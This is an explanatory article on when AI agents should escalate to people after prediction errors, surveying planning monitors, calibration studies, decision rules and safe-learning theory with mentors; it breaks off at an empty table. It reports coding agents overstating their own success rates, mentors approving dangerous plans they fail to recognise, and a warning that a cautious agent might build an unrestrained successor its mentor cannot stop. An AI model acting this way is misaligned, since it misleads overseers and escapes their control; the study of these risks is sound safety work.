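# Should an AI agent ask for help more after its predictions prove wrong?

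## What counts as a wrong prediction and what asking for help involves

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, clicking through web pages or steering a robot. It observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Each choice depends on a prediction of what the action will do, and the part of the agent that makes these predictions is its world model. The world model may be a set of rules written by engineers, or it may be implicit in what a language model learned in training. A prediction error is a mismatch between what the agent expected to observe and what it observed. Developers have to decide whether an agent should consult people more, or do less on its own, as these errors accumulate. Error-triggered help-seeking is any rule or habit that makes it do either.

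Suppose a software agent is moving a company's customer records into a new database. According to the migration notes, the customer table has 10,000 rows. The agent runs the copy, counts the rows in the new table and finds 7,200. The only remaining step is to delete the old database. The copy may have failed partway, the notes may be out of date, or the copying script may be designed to leave out closed accounts. The agent cannot tell which from the number alone, and it has at least six ways to proceed.

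| Response | What the agent does | What it needs from a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Assumes the notes are old and deletes the old database | Nothing |
| Check again | Counts the old table, or reads the log of the copy | Nothing |
| Replan | Repeats the copy in smaller batches | Nothing |
| Ask a question | Asks whether the new table should include closed accounts | A fact |
| Request approval | Proposes the deletion and waits | A yes or a no |
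| Hand over | Leaves both databases alone and describes their state | The rest of the work |

An agent makes a request when it stops and turns to a helper, usually a person but sometimes a stronger model, to ask a question, get approval or hand over the task. Missed help is a failure to make a request that was needed, as when the copy really did lose 2,800 customers and the agent deletes the old database without asking. The agent can also make a needless request, such as waking an administrator at night to find out something it could have learned by counting the rows in the old table.

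Carrying on after an error can be a reasonable option, because agents often recover by themselves. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of language-model agents on computer and web tasks. The agents resolved 725 of the errors without outside help, often within a few steps. They resolved 55% on a set of desktop and browser tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks, though the web runs used a different model and agent design. A rule that sent every error to a person would have interrupted many agents that were about to recover. It is unclear how far this applies to the database. A fair chance of recovery is much less reassuring when the next action is a deletion than when it is a mouse click.

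An error in this sense is also slightly different from a prediction error. In one run that Duan and colleagues describe, an agent looking for flights selects the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field, types "SEA" into it at step 4, and recognises the problem only at step 5, so the surprise comes after the mistake. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators could find no point at which the agent recognised the error. Help-seeking that depends on surprise therefore starts late in some cases and has no trigger in others.

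### The world, the agent's ability and the user's wishes

The missing rows are an error about the world, but an agent can also be wrong about its own chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent running on the same model how likely each finished patch was to be correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, while the true success rate was 22%.

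Errors about what the user wants are harder to catch because the agent may observe exactly what it expected. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that surprises the user by immediately paying a bill from their checking account. The payment goes through as planned, but the user's expectation proves wrong. As a remedy, the paper tests having a language model ask questions until it can identify the user's real goals, with a second model playing the user.

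Error-triggered help-seeking mainly concerns errors of the first sort, those about the world, but evidence on the other two sorts is also relevant. An agent often cannot tell which sort of error it has made. The 2,800 missing rows could reflect a broken copy or a user who never wanted closed accounts moved, and only the user can settle whether they wanted those accounts moved. In addition, a surprise about the world is a reason to ask only if it changes the agent's chance of finishing the job properly alone, so an agent that judges that chance badly will misuse even a surprise that it notices. Much of the evidence on language models consists of stated probabilities of success, which experimenters can elicit more easily than they can inspect a world model.

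### Expectation checking in planners and the metacognitive loop

Robot programmers dealt with failed predictions long before language models. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how the Stanford Research Institute's wheeled robot carried out its plans. For every action, a planning program called STRIPS stored what must be true beforehand and which statements about the world the action would add or delete. A second program, PLANEX1, used this information to work out, for each point in the plan, the set of statements that had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every action, it checked these sets against the robot's current model of the world, starting from the end of the plan. If the final set held, the task was done. Otherwise, PLANEX1 ran the action that followed the first set found to hold. If no set held, it called for a new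 plan.

Fikes describes an expected run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a faulty map. The robot bumps into a box that isn't on the map, photographs it, adds it to the map and tries again. It finds another box already where the plan would have put it, so it skips a push. It reaches a closed door that the map shows as open, and replans a route through two other doors. PLANEX1 checked only the facts that later steps depended on. This restriction is useful because any number of surprises could occur without affecting the run, as long as the rest of the plan still worked.

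Munson's *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971) gave a formal account of the same problem, and Wilkins's *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (1984) extended monitoring and replanning in a later system. More recently, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha's *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) simulates a rescue boat that compares its count of survivors aboard with the number it delivers. If waves have swept someone overboard, the boat delivers fewer people than it counted and can go back to search. With unlimited time and waves covering at least a tenth of the map, boats that went back saved many more people than boats that did not. Under a limit of 1,000 time steps, the advantage almost vanished because searching again takes time.

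PLANEX1 could not ask a person for help, but *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) describes a system that can. Its "metacognitive loop" has three stages: note an anomaly, assess it, and guide a response. An anomaly is a prediction error, meaning a deviation from expected values or outcomes. The system compares each anomaly with a stored list of known types, and if one matches, it uses a set of repairs for that type. If none matches, it falls back on general options: ask for help, use trial and error, put the task on hold, give up, or ignore the problem.

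The loop works only if the agent has an expectation. Anderson and Perlis mention a driverless vehicle in a US military contest that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect. The vehicle had no expectation that it would move forward, so standing still did not violate one. An agent that migrates a database without any idea of how many rows to expect has the same problem.

### Noise and distribution shift

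Some prediction errors are noise, which means they will recur at the same rate whatever anyone does. If customers join and leave every day, a predicted row count will be off by a few dozen today and again tomorrow. Other errors show that the agent's model no longer fits. For example, if the company moved all closed accounts to an archive last month, the agent is wrong about what the database contains, and its later steps may go wrong for the same reason. Distribution shift is the general term for a change in the world, the task or the helper that makes past data a poor guide.

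One error seldom shows whether the world has changed or a sound model has made an occasional mistake. Suppose a sound world model gets 5% of its step-by-step predictions wrong, each independently of the others. Over a twenty-step task, the agent has a 64% chance of meeting at least one error even if nothing has changed. Three or more errors within five given steps would happen by chance only about once in 860 tries, so a cluster like that is decent evidence of a shift. Adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that makes predictions more cautious after each miss, similarly uses the record of recent errors. But a single earlier mistake can also cause a cluster of errors when the world has stayed the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists among its sources of uncertainty an early parsing error that spreads to later steps, and matches it with replanning, rollback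 or early intervention.

The database agent has only one error to go on, so it has to judge that error by its size. A gap of 2,800 rows is far outside the usual daily drift of a few dozen. But a drop that large is routine if the company purges old accounts every quarter. The agent may have no record of past purges that an administrator remembers, which is a reason to ask.

Confusing noise with shift has a price, which Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, put into a formula. Let *D* be the number of real changes that a monitor detects over some period and *V* the average benefit of responding to one. Let *F* be the number of false alarms and *I* the average cost of a needless intervention. Leaving aside the cost of running the monitor, it improves performance when

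*D* × *V* > *F* × *I*.

If a justified request saves fifty minutes of repair work and a needless one wastes five minutes of someone's time, monitoring saves time overall as long as there are fewer than ten false alarms for each real problem. This limit changes with the stakes, and the number of false alarms, *F*, can grow quickly in noisy surroundings.

Anderson and colleagues' experiments support this for learning, but they did not test asking for help, because none of the learners could consult anyone. A simple learner spent 10,000 moves on an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two corners, and then the rewards abruptly changed. A version that discarded everything it had learned after three violated expectations beat the ordinary learner when the change was large. After very small changes, such drastic responses could leave performance worse than doing nothing. The best version overall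 chose between doing nothing, adjusting slightly and starting again, although it did somewhat poorly on medium-sized changes. They do suggest that a system facing a problem it cannot solve could move to a safe state and call for help, which they thought would be a significant improvement on the practice of the time.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that asks for help when it feels unsure needs its confidence to be right in two separate ways. Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the jobs the agent gives a 70% chance should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the cases that will succeed than to those that will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random,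 the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between its successes and failures, and vice versa. If it succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always states 35%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which tasks to check. Kaddour and colleagues produced a result close to this. GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing finished patches, predicted 73% success against a true rate of 35%. A standard correction, which passes every stated probability through one increasing curve, cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.01. But an increasing curve cannot change the order of the cases, so discrimination stayed at an AUROC of 0.58, with a margin of error that includes chance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026)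 reports a similar result for 554 decisions by the older model GPT-4.1. Recalibration cut average overconfidence from 44 percentage points to roughly zero, while AUROC changed little, from 0.644 to 0.623.

Calibration mostly determines how often an agent asks for help, and discrimination determines whether it asks in the right cases. An agent can grow less confident without getting better at telling those cases apart. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the work, and confidence fell over time in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5 runs. It fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in those that failed. An agent with this pattern would ask for help more often as the job went on, but would be no better at choosing when to ask.

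Extra caution can still help if the agent already ranks cases somewhat better than chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could solve about half. After seeing its earlier failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to around 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. Turning down contracts at random would have earned nothing on average, so the gain must have come from a ranking the model already had but had been too overconfident to use. GPT 4.1 also saw its failures, but it hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

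*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that an AUROC score pooled over many tasks can reflect how hard each task is or how many steps have passed. An agent that is always less confident about big databases may score well even if it cannot tell whether a particular migration is failing. A stricter test compares attempts at the same task that have reached the same step, and it measures the ability an agent needs to ask for help in response to errors. Agents that act in physical or simulated spaces show a related weakness. Across the eight models in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), confidence was a poorer guide to judgments about what a single step had changed than to judgments about current progress. This matters because noticing a prediction error is largely a matter of judging what a single step has changed.

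### Who or what starts a request

An agent can trigger a request for help itself, without anyone outside telling it to stop. ALFRED, a dialogue system for directing trains that Anderson and Perlis describe, detected that it did not know a word in the command "Send the Metro to Boston". It asked what "Metro" meant and carried out the order once the user explained. A language-model agent that reads "7,200" and decides to write to the administrator also triggers its own request, as does a system that has learned from data which cases to pass to a helper, an approach known as learning to defer.

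Developers can also put the trigger in the software around the agent. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) turns an agent's successful run on a phone or computer into a small stored program that repeats the task without calling a language model at each step. Before every action, the program checks that the screen looks as expected. If it doesn't, control returns to the full agent, so the helper is a more capable system and no person need be involved. Other software triggers don't depend on prediction errors. *Pinocchio* (2026) suggests running irreversible actions such as database changes automatically only when a confidence score clears a threshold, and holding the rest for a person. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) has fixed checkpoints at which the user must approve any change to the system's model of what its equipment can do. An agent behind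 a fixed checkpoint will ask for approval before the deletion regardless of whether it found 7,200 rows or 10,000. That may be sensible, but it isn't evidence that the agent responds to surprise, and the requests will stop if someone removes the checkpoint.

Finally, the trigger can be an objection from the user. In an older train system that Anderson and Perlis discuss, the user says "Send the Boston train to New York", watches the wrong train leave, and says "No, send the Boston train to New York". The original program would have sent the same train again. Their version treats the repeated command as a sign that it misunderstood which train the user meant, and picks another. If there is no other train in Boston, it asks the user to name the train. This kind of trigger catches errors about the user's wishes that the agent could not notice alone. But it requires the user to be watching, and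 in this example the user objects only after the wrong train has left.

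## When a past error is a reason to ask, and when it comes too late

An agent cannot undo a past error by asking for help. The error is a reason to ask only if it changes what the agent should expect from its next action. Decision theory expresses this as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that the next action goes wrong if the agent acts alone, and *r* the chance that it still goes wrong after help. Let *C* be the cost if it does go wrong, and *k* the price of the request, which covers the helper's time and the delay. The agent should ask when

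(*p* − *r*) × *C* > *k*.

Past errors affect this rule's result only through *p*, because an agent that has just been wrong may have an outdated picture of the world.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the world has changed since the agent learned about it. For instance, the company in the migration example may have moved its closed accounts to an archive. Each of the agent's actions goes wrong 10% of the time if nothing has changed, and 60% of the time if something has. An error counts as a loss of 10 units and a request as a loss of 3. Help always prevents the error, so the agent should ask when the chance of error exceeds 30%.

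At the start, the chance that the next action goes wrong is (0.95 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.60) = 12.5%. Errors are six times as common in a changed world, so after one error the odds that the world has changed rise sixfold, from 1:19 to 6:19, or a probability of 24%. The chance that the next action goes wrong is then (0.76 × 0.10) + (0.24 × 0.60) = 22%. Each further error multiplies the odds by six. Each success multiplies them by 4/9, because actions succeed 40% of the time in a changed world and 90% in an unchanged one.

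| What has happened | Chance that the world has changed | Chance that the next action goes wrong | Expected loss from acting alone | Ask, at a price of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 12.5% | 1.25 | No |
| One error | 24% | 22% | 2.2 | No |
| Two errors | 65% | 43% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Two errors, then a success | 46% | 33% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Two errors, then two successes | 27% | 24% | 2.4 | No |

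The last two rows leave out a practical difficulty. After two errors the agent asks for help, and success that comes from that help is not evidence about its own model. To regain autonomy, the agent has to record what it would have done and compare that with the helper's answer. Otherwise the estimate stays at 43% and the agent keeps asking indefinitely.

The spacing of errors matters too. An error, a success and another error leave the risk at 33%, so the agent asks. With two successes between the errors, the risk is 24% and the agent doesn't ask. A long run of successes can also make the agent very slow to react. After ten in a row, the agent would need six consecutive errors before it asked. This slowness is a flaw in the example, which assumes that the world changed before the job began or not at all. An agent that allows for a change at any moment would respond sooner.

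Errors justify asking for help in this example because they cluster. If they were only noise, two errors in a row would not make the third action riskier than the first. The helper must also know better than the agent. An administrator who has not heard about the archive will make the same mistakes, so *r* is as high as *p* and asking achieves nothing. Finally, asking must take no more effort than the agent would need to repair its model alone.

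### Four positions on past errors

Developers could draw quite different policies from this arithmetic, the simplest being to ask after every error. This policy needs no probabilities, which helps when agents estimate their own chances as badly as the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested. One answer can also correct the agent's model for the rest of the job, a benefit the table leaves out. Suppose there are ten actions to go, and a single request would tell the agent whether the world has changed and how, leaving only the ordinary 10% error rate. Before any error, the expected loss from asking is 3 + 10 = 13 units, slightly more than the 12.5 units from never asking. After one error, the expected loss from asking is still 13 units, but the loss from never asking rises to 22. Asking at once also gives a slightly lower expected loss than waiting for a second error, so one error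 can be enough reason to ask in a long task.

The policy does badly when most errors are noise. Over 100 actions in an unchanged world, the agent would make about ten errors and spend 30 units on requests, although it would have learned from the first answer that nothing had changed.

Others would ignore the agent's record and consider only how much an answer would help from now on. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built such a rule for language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and simulates the user's replies to several candidate questions. A question's value is how much the reply is expected to improve the usefulness of the agent's best action. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking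 and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a similar idea to grade agents. It sets planning problems in which a person knows facts that the agent lacks. For each fact, a solver computes how much worse the plan could turn out if the agent never learned it, so a fact that would not change the plan is not worth asking about, however uncertain the agent is.

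The worked example partly supports this position. An agent that has made two errors separated by two successes has a 24% chance of going wrong, and it should not ask just because it has failed twice. But a forward-looking rule needs an accurate estimate of *p*. An agent that keeps estimating its error rate at 12.5% will value a request at 1.25 units after every failure and never make one. Tests like Dong and colleagues' cannot detect this problem because their dialogues end when the agent commits to an action, so it never has to revise its beliefs after a failure.

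Another view is that stakes and reversibility should decide when the agent asks. In the example, a potential loss of more than 30 units justifies a request before every action, because the chance of error is at least 10% even if nothing has changed. A potential loss of less than 5 units never justifies one, because the chance cannot exceed 60%. The record of errors makes a difference only between these limits. This is a strong argument for always requiring approval for deletions and letting the agent read logs without asking. It also supports making backups, which lower *C* for every later action. Between the limits, though, a policy based on stakes alone has the same rule for asking after two errors as after none. If an error would lose 10 units, the policy either requires a request at the start, which uses 3 units to avoid an expected loss of 1.25, or lets the agent act without asking after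 two errors, when the expected loss is 4.3.

The remaining option is to test or repair first and ask only if that fails. Suppose a test adds a loss of 1 unit, reveals whether the world has changed, and lets the agent correct its model if so. The agent then returns to a 10% chance of error, and its total expected loss is 2 units. That is less than the loss from a request and, after one error, less than the 2.2 units the agent would lose by carrying on. So one error can justify a test when it does not justify a request. The repair doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose the test always reveals a change, but the agent can correct its model only some of the time and asks when it cannot. After two errors, testing first still has a lower expected loss than asking at once, as long as the correction works in about a quarter of cases. The recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded suggest that agents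 often do much better than that, at least on ordinary computer tasks. But a test may rely on the same false assumption as the action that failed, and the agent cannot learn from a row count whether the user wanted closed accounts moved.

The expected-cost rule can include all of these considerations. Stakes are part of *C*, a test is one more action to compare, and errors change *p*. In practice, the four positions differ over which of these quantities an agent can estimate well enough to act on. If it can't estimate *p* at all, a crude rule based on stakes, with a quick test after each error, is probably safer than an exact calculation from a bad estimate.

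### Bayesian self-escalation

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies the same reasoning to a small language model that can pass its task to a larger one partway through an answer. The small model keeps a running probability that its finished answer will be correct. Each token (a word or part of a word) supplies a little evidence, such as how evenly the model divides its probability between possible next tokens. A formula fitted to earlier answers known to be right or wrong turns this evidence into a multiplier on the odds of success, much as each error in the worked example multiplied the odds of a changed world by six. Shaikh's evidence is the model's uncertainty rather than its failed predictions, but the same arithmetic would work for both.

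Let *b* be the small model's current chance of success and *q* the larger model's. Handing over costs *k* and leaves an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *C*. Finishing the answer costs *m* in remaining computation and leaves an expected loss of (1 − *b*) × *C*. The small model should hand over when

*b* < *q* − (*k* − *m*) / *C*.

This is the expected-cost rule, except that it subtracts the computation saved by handing over. Shaikh calls the threshold myopic because it compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out the option of writing a little more before deciding.

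The best policy takes that option into account. A program can compute it by working backwards from the last token, where the only choices are to answer or hand over. At each earlier token, it finds the choice with the lowest expected loss for every possible value of *b*. Shaikh proves that the resulting policy always sets a threshold for *b*, which may differ from token to token. The model hands over when *b* is at or below the threshold and continues when *b* is above it. The proof assumes that, given whether the answer will turn out right or wrong, each piece of evidence is independent of the others. Shaikh acknowledges that this is false for real text.

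In a simulation of 40,000 queries, the small model succeeded 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each of 40 tokens. The myopic threshold at the first token was about 83%, far above the starting chance of 60%, so the small model gave up on 62% of queries after one token. The optimal threshold was between 2% and 8% until the last token, then jumped to 75%. The penalty for another token was so small that it was nearly always worth waiting for more evidence. The optimal policy got 96.0% of answers right and handed over 40% of queries, while the myopic policy got 93.4% right, handed over 68% and used more computation.

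Both policies assume that *b* is right. When it is wrong, Shaikh's bound limits the regret, which is the extra expected cost compared with a model that makes the best possible use of the same evidence. At the myopic threshold, regret is at most *C* times the average gap between the estimated chance of success and the best estimate the evidence allows. If the average gap is 5 percentage points and a wrong answer costs 10 units, the regret is at most half a unit. At any other threshold, the bound has an additional term, because the two choices no longer cost the same at the point where the decision flips.

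Shaikh describes this as a dependence on calibration, but good calibration alone does not make the gap small, since an agent can be well calibrated by always stating its average success rate. Shaikh therefore recommends fitting the estimate to minimise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). This score penalises an agent for failing to distinguish likely successes from likely failures, as well as for poor calibration.

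When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look exactly like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over 37% of the time instead of 47%. Changing the threshold can't catch a mistake the model is confident about. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule, but that goes further than the evidence. The bound is only an upper limit, and in the main simulation, changing only the rule and keeping the same beliefs removed about two-fifths of the wrong answers.

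The test on real models was small. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters attempted 257 short programming tasks and could hand over to a version with 7 billion. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The running estimate was no better than chance at the start of an answer and reached an AUROC of 0.76 by the end. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. A rival method that finished every answer before deciding needed about 44% more tokens to do as well. But Shaikh counts a token from the large model as equal to one from the small model, which makes methods that hand over often look more efficient than they are. The test also used a fixed threshold instead of the optimal ones, and only one pair of models, both old and weak by current standards.

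Of the 97 tasks that the paper's small model failed, the large model serving as its helper also failed 43, or 44%. The tasks on which an agent most needs help are often hard for the helper too. If help failed 44% of the time in the worked example, asking would be worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeded 54%. Two errors raise that chance to 43%, which would no longer be enough, so the agent should wait for a third.

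### Errors that cannot be undone

Waiting for more evidence has little downside in Shaikh's model because an unfinished answer harms nobody. The agent in the worked example, however, gets its evidence by making two errors, each with a loss of 10 units, before it first asks for help. If one of those errors is deleting the only copy of a database, the agent learns from it too late to prevent the loss.

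Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine whether an agent can avoid irreparable errors without asking constantly. In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's. The goal is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as *T* grows.

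To do this, the agent must be able to apply what it learns in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent reuses an action the mentor chose for a similar input, the action is nearly as safe as what the mentor would choose for the current one. The possible loss of safety is proportional to the distance between the two inputs.

Even so, the first result is negative. For any algorithm whose rate of asking for help falls to zero, there are problems on which regret approaches 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. The proof relies on many small hidden risks. Suppose the inputs are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 short sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe in each section. The wrong action carries a risk of at most 1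 in 20,000, falling to zero at the section's edges, so local generalization holds. But asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that makes 1,000 requests over a million rounds must guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections, and half of its guesses will be wrong. Over all those rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at best about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm that meets both goals. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks for help at random to update the weights, and otherwise uses them to pick a policy. Before acting, it checks the stored inputs from earlier requests where the mentor took the action it is about to take, and asks for help if even the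 nearest one is too far from the current input. Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

In this algorithm, unfamiliarity triggers requests for help. Past errors could not, because the agent never observes how risky an action was, and a catastrophe leaves no later round in which to be more careful. When the agent asks, it learns that the mentor disagrees with some of its candidate policies, and it gives those policies less weight. But however often this happens, the agent makes random requests at the same rate.

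The guarantee allows more requests for help when situations are complicated. If a single number describes each input, the limit on requests over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T* to the power 5/6. With ten numbers, the power is 41/42. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit over a million rounds is 100,000 requests with one number and about 720,000 with ten. The share of rounds in which the agent asks eventually falls toward zero, but an agent that asks in most of its first million rounds has little autonomy.

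In this first model, the agent only has to stay safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions determine which situations they meet next. Its example is a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Even a highly intelligent agent could not work out which is which, but a mentor could tell it. Under assumptions much like the earlier ones, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help still falls to zero. This comparison is stricter than most in learning theory because the mentor's reward is measured along the mentor's own path, so an agent that ruins its situation gets no credit for doing as well as it can from there.

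Plaut and colleagues also note in this later paper that their theory does not capture how people learn from experiences that are bad but survivable. For example, someone who gets food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. Yet this is the case in which a past error can come early enough to help, because a minor error warns of a serious one. Suppose the agent in the worked example has made one harmless error, and its next action is a deletion that would cause a loss of 20 units if wrong, instead of 10. The threshold for asking falls to 15%. The harmless error has raised the chance of going wrong from 12.5%, at which the agent would have gone ahead, to 22%, so the agent should now ask.

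### Pessimistic agents with mentors

A different line of theory makes the agent cautious by having it plan for the worst. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a very large set of possible world models and gives each a probability, which it updates as it observes the world. It then takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome across them. The agent tends to defer to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this pessimistic plan, and it always defers when every plan's worst case is no reward at all.

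Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, there is a model that matches the true model of the world except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, every observation fits both models equally well, so the agent cannot rule out the altered one. A pessimistic agent that takes enough models into account will therefore avoid the event or leave the decision to the mentor. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance, but a computer must be able to recognise them within set limits of time and memory. The ideal agent is also intractable except with very simple models.

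Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach stronger results with a simpler design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a huge loss possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It yields to a mentor whenever the value it predicts for its own best plan falls to −1 or lower. It also yields at random moments, less and less often, to learn. The expected number of times it yields for safety has a fixed limit, however long it runs. Its shortfall against the best of its mentors also shrinks at a known rate, which Cohen and Hutter could not show for the earlier design.

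For Ebtekar and Cohen, too, novelty is the main reason to ask for help, but past events also matter. The first time a simple kind of disaster occurs, it is by definition unprecedented, so the agent yields at once and the mentor can take precautions or shut the agent down. A routine error that has already happened many times does not trigger a request in this way. This distinction is sensible, but yielding after a disaster helps only if the mentor can still prevent further harm.

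Both designs have the mentor take over, which is safer than having the mentor approve the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even one the mentor would never have carried out. An administrator who would never delete the old database before checking the archive might still approve a long migration script that does so. Relying on the mentor's habits also makes the agent treat good surprises like bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen note that it may never achieve anything new beyond its mentors' abilities. They also warn that it could build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Both agents are ideals that no computer can run exactly.

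### What the proofs leave to measurement

No theorem can establish how often a real agent's errors cluster, how much its helper knows or how disruptive an interruption is. The proofs about mentors also assume a helper who always answers and whose policy stays the same. Above all, they assume that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues compare their algorithms' need for exact distances between situations to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

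*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen, Plaut and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can go. An agent was trained on a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running to the right. The agent could ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, to choose its next move. It asked when its own choice looked uncertain by one of five measures.

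Asking improved the results, but the requests mostly came late. The agent seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It usually asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found nothing there, so in effect it sought help once its expectation of a reward had failed. An agent that asked equally often but at random moments did significantly better. Trinh and colleagues suspect this was because random requests came earlier, before the agent had passed the coin.

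They then tried a standard anomaly detector, which looked for unusual images or unusual patterns in the agent's internal representation of the scene. It beat the measures of uncertainty but was only about as good as asking at random. To find out what was possible, they trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running to the right had always been enough. Both policies outperformed every other method, but a deployed agent would not have the test levels to train on. An agent that uses its own internal representation to detect unfamiliar situations can detect only what training has taught it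 to represent, so it may not detect a problem until it has hit the wall.

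## How adaptive conformal prediction raises caution after each miss

An agent that cannot recognise an unfamiliar situation can still count how often its predictions fail. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) uses that count to set the agent's level of caution. The agent predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. ACI enlarges the set after a miss (an outcome outside the set) and shrinks it after a hit. This limits the rate of misses however the world changes, but only in the long run. ACI needs neither a detector of unfamiliar inputs nor a mentor whose policy stays the same.

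### Ordinary conformal prediction

Suppose the agent in the migration example now copies the customer table every night and predicts how many rows the copy will contain. Conformal prediction scores how badly each outcome fits its prediction. Here, the score is the difference between the predicted and actual number of rows. The agent has scores from 99 earlier nights, which form the calibration set. To be right 90% of the time, it sorts these scores and takes the 90th smallest, known as the 90% quantile. If this is 40 rows and the agent predicts 10,000 rows tonight, its prediction set runs from 9,960 to 10,040.

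The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 100 nights, including tonight, were equally likely to come in any order. Tonight's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The outcome is in the set if its score ranks among the lowest 90, so the chance of a hit is 90%. This argument works for any prediction method, so even a poor world model produces valid sets, though they are wider.

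Distribution shift breaks the assumption. If the company moves 2,800 closed accounts to an archive, tonight's score will be about 2,800, far above all the others. Adding new scores to the calibration set fixes this only slowly. An agent that keeps making the same predictions will miss about a dozen nights in a row before the 90% quantile reaches the post-change scores. With 990 earlier nights on record, it will miss about 110.

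### The ACI update

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the scores and the calibration set but let the quantile move. Let α be the target rate of misses, here 0.1. At step *t*, the agent uses a working rate α_t and builds its set from the 1 − α_t quantile. It then observes the outcome and sets err_t to 1 for a miss or 0 for a hit. The update is

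α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. If γ is 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss. The table applies this to the 99 recorded scores, supposing that the 94th smallest is 55 rows and the largest is 80.

| What has happened | α_t | Score used as the cut-off | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
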